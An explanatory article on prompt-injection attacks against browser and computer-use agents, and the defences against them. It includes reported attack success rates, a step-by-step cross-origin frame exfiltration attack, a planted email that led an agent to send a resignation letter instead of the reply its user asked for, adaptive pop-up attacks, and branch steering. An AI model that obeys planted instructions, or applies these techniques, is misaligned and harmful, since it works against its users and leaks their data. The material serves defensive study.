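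A car with two sensors needs a rule for when they disagree about whether someone is in the road. If it brakes when either sensor detects a person, an attacker can't hide someone by deceiving only the lidar, but can stop the car by making either sensor detect a person who isn't there. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents a false detection in one from stopping the car, but lets an attacker hide a person by deceiving just one. A third independent sensor can settle the disagreement if the attacker hasn't deceived it too.

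The car should slow down until it resolves the disagreement, as Sato and colleagues suggest. Halving its speed from 60 to 30 km/h cuts the braking distance from about 20 metres to 5 and gives the sensors more time to detect the person. The car can also look for the attack itself, since lidar removal attacks leave a distinctive pattern of random points.

If the satellite position conflicts with the other sensors, the car can stop using it and navigate by its cameras, lidar and wheel sensors for a while, much as pilots fall back on other instruments. If it still can't work out where it is, it should stop somewhere safe. The Cruise crash shows that even pulling over can be dangerous when the car is wrong about its surroundings. A drone has less choice because it has to land before its battery runs out, and a planted sign can change where it chooses to land.

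## How well agents resist planted content

Developers train models on attacks to make them better at ignoring planted text. They also add software that inspects pages, checks the agent's proposed actions, or warns the agent about planted text. (Permissions and confirmation prompts serve a different purpose, which is to limit the damage once an agent has been fooled.)

Two results seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, says that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with the strongest safeguards on. But in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) broke through published defences about 92% of the time, using an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and revises the attack in response to it.

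### Training the agent on attacks

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI built a second language model to attack the agent, and the two improve in turn:

1. The attacker writes a planted instruction, such as an email for the agent to find in the user's inbox.
2. A simulator runs the agent on a task where it comes across the email, and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
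3. The attacker revises the email using this record, and can repeat the simulation several times before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever worked.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that still succeed.

One attack found this way used an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, sent the letter on the user's behalf and never wrote the reply.

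Reinforcement learning suits this search because an attack may take tens or hundreds of steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it worked. OpenAI's attacker can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see, though Guardio obtained similar information from Comet by intercepting its messages.

According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that human testers and outside reports had missed. The company shipped a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025 but did not publish success rates from before and after the retraining. Training covers only the kinds of attack that the search finds, so a new kind may still work.

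### Detectors, action checks and warnings

A detector inspects a page for signs of an attack. SnapGuard uses only the screenshot. It measures how much the brightness varies and checks the text for phrases that call for an action. WARD is a small model that labels a page malicious or benign based on the user's task, the screenshot and the page's HTML (the code from which the browser builds the page). Anthropic's products use detectors called probes, which flag content that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it.

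Before the agent acts, DeAction gives a guard model the user's task, the current screenshot, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action. If the action doesn't fit the task, the guard blocks it and explains why, so the agent can try something else. For example, an agent comparing television prices has no reason to turn on notifications, so the guard can stop that click even if the pop-up looks genuine. Signing in to a shop is harder to judge because many real tasks require it.

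Anthropic's "auto mode" combines probes that inspect incoming content with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

The simplest defence is to warn the agent in its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore pop-ups or reject requests that conflict with the user's goal. In-Context Defense adds a few worked examples in which an agent reasons about a suspicious page before acting. Both rely on the judgement of the model that the attacker is trying to mislead, and neither blocks the action if that judgement fails.

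### What the developers report

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. This table combines Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 with the company's later cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Model | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
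| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.6 | 17.8%; 78.6% of scenarios | 9.7%; 57.1% of scenarios |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts, earlier test | Opus 4.6 | 0.49%; 2.83% of scenarios | 0.08%; 0.77% of scenarios |
| Browser, 10 attempts, later tests | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
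| | Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The models used extended thinking, except Opus 4.6 in the browser. The safeguards for the three newer models were probes alone in the computer-use tests and auto mode in the later browser tests.

Nearly a third of the browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, compared with one in 1,290 with auto mode on. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on, but 48 did without it. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran these tests, always uses probes, so ordinary users are never completely unprotected.

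Even with a score of 0 out of 129, up to about 2.3% of similar situations could still be vulnerable, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of them. The attack results also don't show how often auto mode blocks harmless actions, because a safeguard that blocked every action would also score 0%.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with an automated attacker on 389 scenarios, but tested Opus 4.8 with attacks by professional testers on 129 different scenarios. The rise from 0.49% for Opus 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't show that the newer model was weaker.

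For a comparison between companies, Anthropic uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people write planted instructions to mislead leading models, then keeps attacks that work on several of them. The version in the Opus 5 card has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once:

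| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The other two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9% after 15 attempts. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while OpenAI's models ran in their public versions, with any protections those include.

Gray Swan later expanded the benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. On this version, Anthropic reports attack success rates after 15 attempts of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%. The attacks don't adapt to the model under test, so these figures measure resistance to known attacks.

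OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no attack rates to compare with Anthropic's.

### What happens over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt has the same chance q of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

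1 − (1 − q)^k

For Opus 4.6 in the computer-use test, q was 17.8%. Eight attempts should therefore succeed at least once about 79% of the time:

1 − 0.822^8 ≈ 0.79

After 200 attempts, the chance should be almost exactly 100%. Yet Anthropic reports 78.6%, about what the formula predicts for eight.

The formula fails because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The percentages for Opus 4.6 match a test with 14 scenarios, the number in the later cards, of which the attacker broke 11. Suppose the other three were impossible to break, and each attempt on the 11 had a 22.7% chance. The average for a single attempt would be

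(11 × 22.7% + 3 × 0%)/14 ≈ 17.8%

After 200 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 11 scenarios but none of the other three, which is 78.6% of the 14. The real scenarios probably varied more than this, and the attacker also learned from its failures, so even attempts on the same scenario weren't independent.

An average success rate can be misleading about a particular task. About 15 of 2,800 attack attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded, all in the same scenario. In that scenario, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, which gives an attacker a 54% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. The overall rate of 0.54% greatly understates the risk for a user whose task resembles the vulnerable scenario.

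### The same model against a stronger attacker

Opus 5's results on coding tasks changed dramatically when Gray Swan improved its automated attacker, Shade. Gray Swan had trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then ran it on Opus 5 in the same scenarios without further training. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with extended thinking on:

| Test of Opus 5 | Without probes | With probes |
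|---|---|---|
| Original Shade | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Original Shade, with fallback to an older model | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Stronger Shade, with fallback | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Anthropic's newer models have classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests. When a classifier blocks a request, the system falls back to Opus 4.8, which is worse at resisting planted text. Anthropic reports that in the second test, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests that received a valid response.

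The stronger Shade had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in all 40 scenarios, even with probes on, and some of those successes were against Opus 5 rather than the fallback model. Anthropic considers this a stress test well beyond what a real attacker could do, because Shade had trained on the exact scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the agent's setup, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

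In an earlier computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, which succeeded on 28.0% of single attempts against the same model.

The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of coding attempts, but every success came through fallback to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. This isn't a fair comparison of the two models, because the classifier decided which requests each one received and may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

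Fallback also caused most of Fable 5.1's failures in the browser. Of the 29 successful attacks without safeguards, 20 were against Opus 4.8, although sessions fell back to that model in only 11% of attempts. Attacks succeeded in about one in six of those attempts, compared with fewer than one in 100 when Fable 5.1 worked without any fallback.

Fable 5.2 still uses Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, so ordinary users should get Opus 4.8 less often. Planted text can still cause a fallback if it looks like a hacking request.

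### AdaptiveVPI: pop-ups revised to beat the defence

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, around pop-ups that look routine, such as a request to confirm that the visitor is human or a notice that their session has expired. The pop-up's button leads somewhere harmful, but its destination appears only in the page's HTML, not in the screenshot or the list of page elements given to the browser agent.

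The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm into 180 pages for each of two types of agent, 360 in all. The computer-use agent received only screenshots, while the browser agent also received a list of page elements. An attack counted as a compromise if the agent requested a malicious file, typed something into a fake login page, or granted a permission on the attacker's page.

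The adaptive attacker was a language model that knew how the defence worked but had no access to its weights. It could change the pop-up's wording and the look of the attacker's pages, but not the user's task or the type of harm. It had up to ten rounds per page and received feedback from the defence or the agent after each trial. The researchers then ran the resulting page three more times to measure the attack's success.

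The table shows compromise rates for the original pages and for the revised ones:

| Defence | Browser agent, original | Browser agent, revised | Computer-use agent, original | Computer-use agent, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not reported | 92.0% | Not reported |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
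| Warning from WASP | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Averaged across all the defences tested, the revised pages compromised the browser agent in 91.99% of runs and the computer-use agent in 91.87%. But the original pages compromised the agents about 90% of the time with no defence, and most defences barely changed that rate. Three of the detectors never flagged the original pages. The 92% average therefore mainly reflects defences that did not detect this kind of attack even before the pages were revised.

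Adapting the attack made the most difference against the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard's early success was partly luck. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity, which flagged pages that scored below a threshold, and the plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots pushed most attack pages below it. When the attacker changed the background, most of the protection disappeared.

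DeAction and In-Context Defense worked better against the harms they were suited to. On the revised pages, DeAction kept the browser agent's compromise rate to 43.3% when the attacker wanted the agent to grant a permission, because doing so rarely fits the user's task. In-Context Defense, which includes examples of refusing to enter a password, kept the computer-use agent's compromise rate to 46.7% on fake login pages.

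Several of the defences stopped nearly all of the older VPI-Bench attacks, in which the pop-up openly states the attacker's task. They failed on AdaptiveVPI's pages for much the same reason that command filters miss fake shops.

### The cost of false alarms

Zhang and colleagues also tried retraining WARD on their attack pages. Its compromise rate on the original pages fell to zero for both agents, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% for both to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser agent. The detector had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks.

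The repeated-attempt formula applies to false alarms too. If each harmless pop-up has an independent 38.9% chance of stopping the computer-use agent, the chance of at least one interruption over five pop-ups is

1 − (1 − 0.389)^5 ≈ 0.91

DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the browser agent, but in only 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent.

### Why both sets of results can be true

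AdaptiveVPI's main tests used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, for both agents and for the attacker. Pages revised against Qwen also compromised two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, at average rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. None of these models is comparable to Opus 5, which resisted about 96% of the attempts in Anthropic's browser test even without safeguards. The DeAction test also replaced the original guard model with Qwen, so it may understate how well DeAction can work.

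The attacks also differed. Anthropic's tests measure whether an agent follows injected instructions, whereas AdaptiveVPI disguises a harmful step as an ordinary part of using a website. The newer models tested in ScamWorld fell for only a minority of its fake websites. Those sites differ from AdaptiveVPI's, so the result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that AdaptiveVPI's pages would fool stronger agents much less often than Qwen, though they would still sometimes be fooled.

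The attackers in Anthropic's browser tests also had less opportunity to adapt. Anthropic says the attacks in the 110-scenario version came from testing Opus 4.7 and were then reused on newer models. A score of zero on those attacks doesn't show what would happen if an attacker spent ten rounds revising a page to get past auto mode. Auto mode's two layers work at different points, but a convincing login page could fool both because neither the page nor the action would look unusual.

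Running AdaptiveVPI's attacker against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 with auto mode on would answer the question more directly. The test would also need to record how often auto mode interrupted harmless tasks.

### Whether the problem is nearly solved

Attack success rates have fallen quickly, which is grounds for optimism. In Anthropic's computer-use test, single attempts without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 0.07% of the time against Fable 5.1 later that year. In the browser, auto mode stopped every attack on the two newest models in the table. These tests deliberately favored the attacker, and Google found few signs of advanced attacks on the public web. For someone using one of these models with all its safeguards on, the chance that any particular page takes over the agent is probably very low.

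Even a low success rate can add up, because one planted message can reach many agents. If a million agents read a message that worked on 0.1% of them, about 1,000 would follow it.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It expects attackers to keep adapting and says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult, but it also expects its cycle of finding attacks and retraining to keep reducing the risk.

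The 2026 results support both parts of that view. Newer models resist known attacks far better, but the stronger version of Shade raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90% without any change to the model. Until a defence can hold against attackers who adapt, a low success rate shows how well an agent resists today's attacks, and a better attacker can raise it again.

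## Limiting what a misled agent can do

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends treating agents like customer-service staff who can issue refunds. A company expects some customers to deceive its staff, so it trains the staff and also caps the refunds to limit its losses. For agents, training, detectors and a recheck before each click reduce the number of mistakes. Other designs assume that some observations will still be wrong, and limit the damage. They restrict which websites the agent can use, fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted, let it read data directly instead of from a picture, or make it ask the user.

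### Keeping websites apart

A web page's origin is the combination of its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number, so the http and https versions of a page have different origins. The same-origin policy prevents scripts on one origin from accessing data on another, even when a malicious page displays the other page in a frame. The policy doesn't stop a browser agent from copying that data from one origin to the other.

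Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents at the University of Washington. In four of them, the agent could read frames from other origins and also type into pages: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity's Comet. An attacker could use this combination to steal data:

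1. The user opens the attacker's page, which displays a page from another site in a frame.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. Planted text tells the agent to include the frame's contents and type the summary into a form.
4. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the contents.

The attack worked on Atlas, and it also worked in reverse, with the planted text inside the frame and the private data on the page around it. The reverse version is more worrying because many sensitive sites block other sites from framing them, whereas ordinary pages often contain frames with advertisements. The researchers found no planted text that worked on the other three browsers, but they tried only simple instructions. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a complete prompt-injection attack.

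The agents in the other three browsers couldn't access frames or act on pages. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky and the most limited. According to the University of Washington, there is no clear way to fix the problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities.

False information can also move between sites through an agent's memory, even if no one has planted an instruction. Comet, for example, combined facts from pages it had read earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that an agent might recognise a fake bank site as phishing, then later give the user the site's phone number.

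*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often browser agents carry data from one site to another. In each run, an agent handled private information on one imitation site, such as a bank or pharmacy, then visited another that contained a planted request for it. Atlas wrote the data into the second site in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150. Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms but in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, perhaps because forms are normally used to collect information.

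Data can also leak without an attacker. Researchers put one site's page in a frame on another site, then asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to summarise everything on the page and type the summary into a text box. It copied data from the framed page into the outer site every time.

Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels each piece of data with its origin and carries the label over to anything the agent writes from it. If the agent tries to enter the data on a site with a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user for approval. This reduced violations in BrowserOS to zero, meaning that no data moved between origins without approval, and added 2% to 6% to the running time. The protection still depends on how carefully users read the warning.

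### How Chrome limits its agent

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that gives the agent two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read from origins on the first list, and can read, click and type on those on the second. The browser doesn't show the agent frames from any other origin. A separate "gating function" determines which origins the task needs. It never receives the contents of web pages, so text planted in them can't influence it directly.

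Another isolated model compares each proposed action with the user's goal. A fixed rule also stops the agent from visiting web addresses it has made up, because an address can carry stolen data to an attacker.

In Brave's attack on Comet, a working gate would have let the agent access Reddit but not Gmail, so the agent could not have read the login code.

Chrome's first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent could act. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing about two months later, found that the agent could still read frames from other origins. Google Cloud still described a limit to relevant origins in August 2026.

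Restricting an agent to certain sites doesn't help when the attack and its target are on the same site, as when a shop's pages contain both the address form and a planted review with a different delivery address. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets limits within a page. For each button or field, it traces the chain of elements that contains it, starting from the top of the DOM. A model classifies each control as needed for the user's task or not, based only on that chain and the task, so a planted review elsewhere on the page can't affect the result. Prismata also removes outsiders' text that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only.

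Prismata reduced the attack success rate in the main tests from 85.5% to 0.7%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites, about 0.1% of the chains contained untrusted text that the system might not isolate in time.

Prismata can't stop an attack that misuses a control the task needs. For example, if the user asks for the best-reviewed water filter, the agent has to read the reviews and use the address form. Prismata also works only on page text, so an agent that uses screenshots would need a different version.

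### Fixing the plan first

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", stops planted text from adding steps to a task. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that it builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted content. For the water filter, it could work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the filter, reads the price and, if it is under $30, orders one to the user's saved address.
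2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs the price, a second model reads the page and returns a number. This model can't change the program or use any tools.
4. The software records where each value came from and checks it against rules before acting. One rule might be that the delivery address must come from the user's account.

The planted review can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it. But it could still make the second model return a false value, so CaMeL also needs the rules.

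The rules are easy to write for a tool such as "send email", which has a named recipient, but much harder for a click at (640, 410), which might place an order or delete an account. For this reason, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer use but leaves out the rules.

The planner has no access to the screens it plans for, so it writes branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. At each point, the program gets a description of the screen, checks it against the planner's predictions, and chooses a branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose tools have fixed meanings.

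Agents completed many fewer tasks with this protection. An ordinary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 of the automatically scored OSWorld tasks. With the plan fixed in advance, Claude completed 31 of those (28.4%) on the first attempt, and 62 (56.9%) at least once in five attempts. The higher figure assumes that someone can tell which attempt was right, and an agent that makes five attempts to buy a filter could buy five of them. The full loss is probably larger, because the ordinary agent had a limit of 15 steps per task.

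Foerster and colleagues report that their design raised the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score on the whole benchmark from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the new design had three attempts and the ordinary agent had one. Of the 339 tasks with automatic scoring, the new design completed 51 on its first attempt, and the ordinary agent completed 60.

Some tasks can't be planned this way. If a user asks an agent to follow an installation guide on a forum, the steps are in the untrusted text, and the agent can't do the job if it ignores them.

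Even with a fixed plan, false page content can influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues, who call this branch steering, put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included a routine for closing cookie banners, so the model reading the page returned the fake banner's position. The click then took the agent to the attacker's site.

Comparing the screenshot with the DOM stopped this attack when the DOM labelled the banner as an advertisement, but not when the attacker could replace that label. A second model, asked to confirm each target, had trouble telling fake banners from real ones and missed an attack that used computed changes to the advertisement's pixels.

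The attacker can still trigger only actions that are already in the plan. Redirecting a bank transfer might require getting false information past several checks in a row, while one false price could be enough to make the program buy the water filter. If the page displays $19 but the shop charges $90, the program reads a price under $30 and places the order.

### Reading data instead of pixels

A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain that number or a formula that produces it. The two look identical in a screenshot, but a program that opens the file can distinguish them. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce used this idea to build an agent that reads and changes files, application databases and the DOM through code. When code isn't enough, the agent hands part of the task to an assistant that operates the screen, as it did in 28 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld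 2.0.

The table compares three ways of running Claude Opus 4.8 on that benchmark:

| Method | Tasks fully completed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent using screenshots | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% |

StateAct cost about $7.80 per task, and the standard agent about $72. StateAct completed about seven more of the 108 tasks, so chance may account for some of its lead. On the shorter tasks of the original OSWorld, the two scored almost the same, at 78.4% and 77.3%. The command-line version also lacked StateAct's assistants and final check, so the missing screen explains only part of its low score.

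Direct access to data doesn't help much when the result is visual, such as an edited photo or the layout of a slide. It also doesn't prevent bad reasoning. Yang and colleagues attribute 38 of StateAct's 79 imperfect results mainly to wrong values or misunderstood instructions.

StateAct's final check addresses belief failures. A separate copy of the model receives the user's request and inspects the saved result, without seeing the first agent's account of its work. In one task, it found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar. But it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined. In most of these, the file was in the right place but had the wrong contents. The checker often repeated the first agent's mistake because it interpreted the request the same way.

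Many applications offer no direct access to their data, so the agent has to use the screen and may misread it. On someone else's online shop, it can read the DOM but not the stock database behind it, so it may still see an old price.

Websites can now offer functions to agents through WebMCP, so an agent can call a shop's "add to basket" function without finding the button. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports two ways to attack this. A malicious site can put instructions for the agent in a function's description. A legitimate site's function can also return a customer review containing planted instructions, which are just as dangerous in structured data as on a web page.

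Direct access can also increase the damage a misled agent does. Chen and colleagues point out that a single command often carries more authority than a click. Deleting a folder might take several clicks and a confirmation on the screen, but only one command from the command line.

### Asking the user

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that an early agent asked the user before 91.0% of the actions that required confirmation, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Among the most serious actions, it asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. On sensitive sites such as email, it also paused if the user stopped watching. These figures don't measure whether users noticed when something was wrong.

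Later accounts describe when agents ask the user before acting but give no comparable rates. Parker writes that Chrome's agent asks before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. The fixed list works even if a page has misled the model. The pause before a payment is less certain if the agent has to recognise the payment itself, because it might not pause at a transfer button labelled "Save draft".

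Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* reports that the business version of Chrome stops before it completes a contract, starts a transaction or sends a mass message. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that Comet continues on its own once started, though it refused to check out when iTnews tried it.

An approval request doesn't help if the user sees the same false screen as the agent. If the shop is fake, "Buy this filter for $19?" looks reasonable to both of them. An agent that writes the request itself may also repeat its mistake, for example by describing a subscription as a single purchase.

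A request for the user's approval is more useful when its facts come from a source the page can't control. The browser can show the site's real address, and the bank can show who will receive the money. Similarly, when OpenAI's Safe Url detects that ChatGPT is about to send private information from a conversation to an outside party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent.

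People also approve requests out of habit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that users often miss or ignore warnings, and that frequent prompts make them less careful. If an agent asked for approval 20 times a day and one request in 1,000 were harmful, the user would see a harmful one about every 50 days.

Asking users for permission less often would help if the agent could choose the right moments to ask. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab describes a 2026 project that trained a model to predict people's permission decisions, using data from a study of those decisions. Such a model could remove many unnecessary prompts, but if it learns from careless approvals, it may approve the same things.

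Waiting for approval also lengthens the gap between observation and action. If the user takes ten minutes to answer, the agent should check the price again before it places the order.

### Which failures each design covers

| Observation failure | Limit the sites | Fix the plan first | Read program state | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread screen | Limits where a wrong click can do harm | Limits the agent to planned actions | Helps where the data is accessible | Helps if the user notices |
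| Outdated observation | No | Only if the plan includes a recheck | Helps if the agent reads the data again just before acting | No, and the wait can make it worse |
| False sign of success | No | Only if the plan checks the result | Helps if the agent can read the saved result | No, because approval comes before the action |
| Planted instructions | Keeps the agent off unrelated sites | Blocks new actions, but not false values | No | Helps if the action looks wrong |
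| Deceptive page | No, if the task needs that page | No, if the plan includes the harmful step | Rarely | Helps if the user spots the deception |
| Real system mistaken for a test | Helps if someone lists the permitted systems | Helps if the plan names the permitted systems | No | Helps if the user knows which systems are real |
| False sensor reading | No | No | No, if the false reading is already in the data | Rarely, because a vehicle may have to react at once |

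In the water filter example, limiting which sites the agent can visit would keep it out of the user's email, and a plan that uses the saved address would defeat the planted review. Neither would help if the shop were fake. But if the user gave the agent a single-use payment card with a $30 limit, the shop could charge no more than $30, even if the agent and the user both believed the shop was real.
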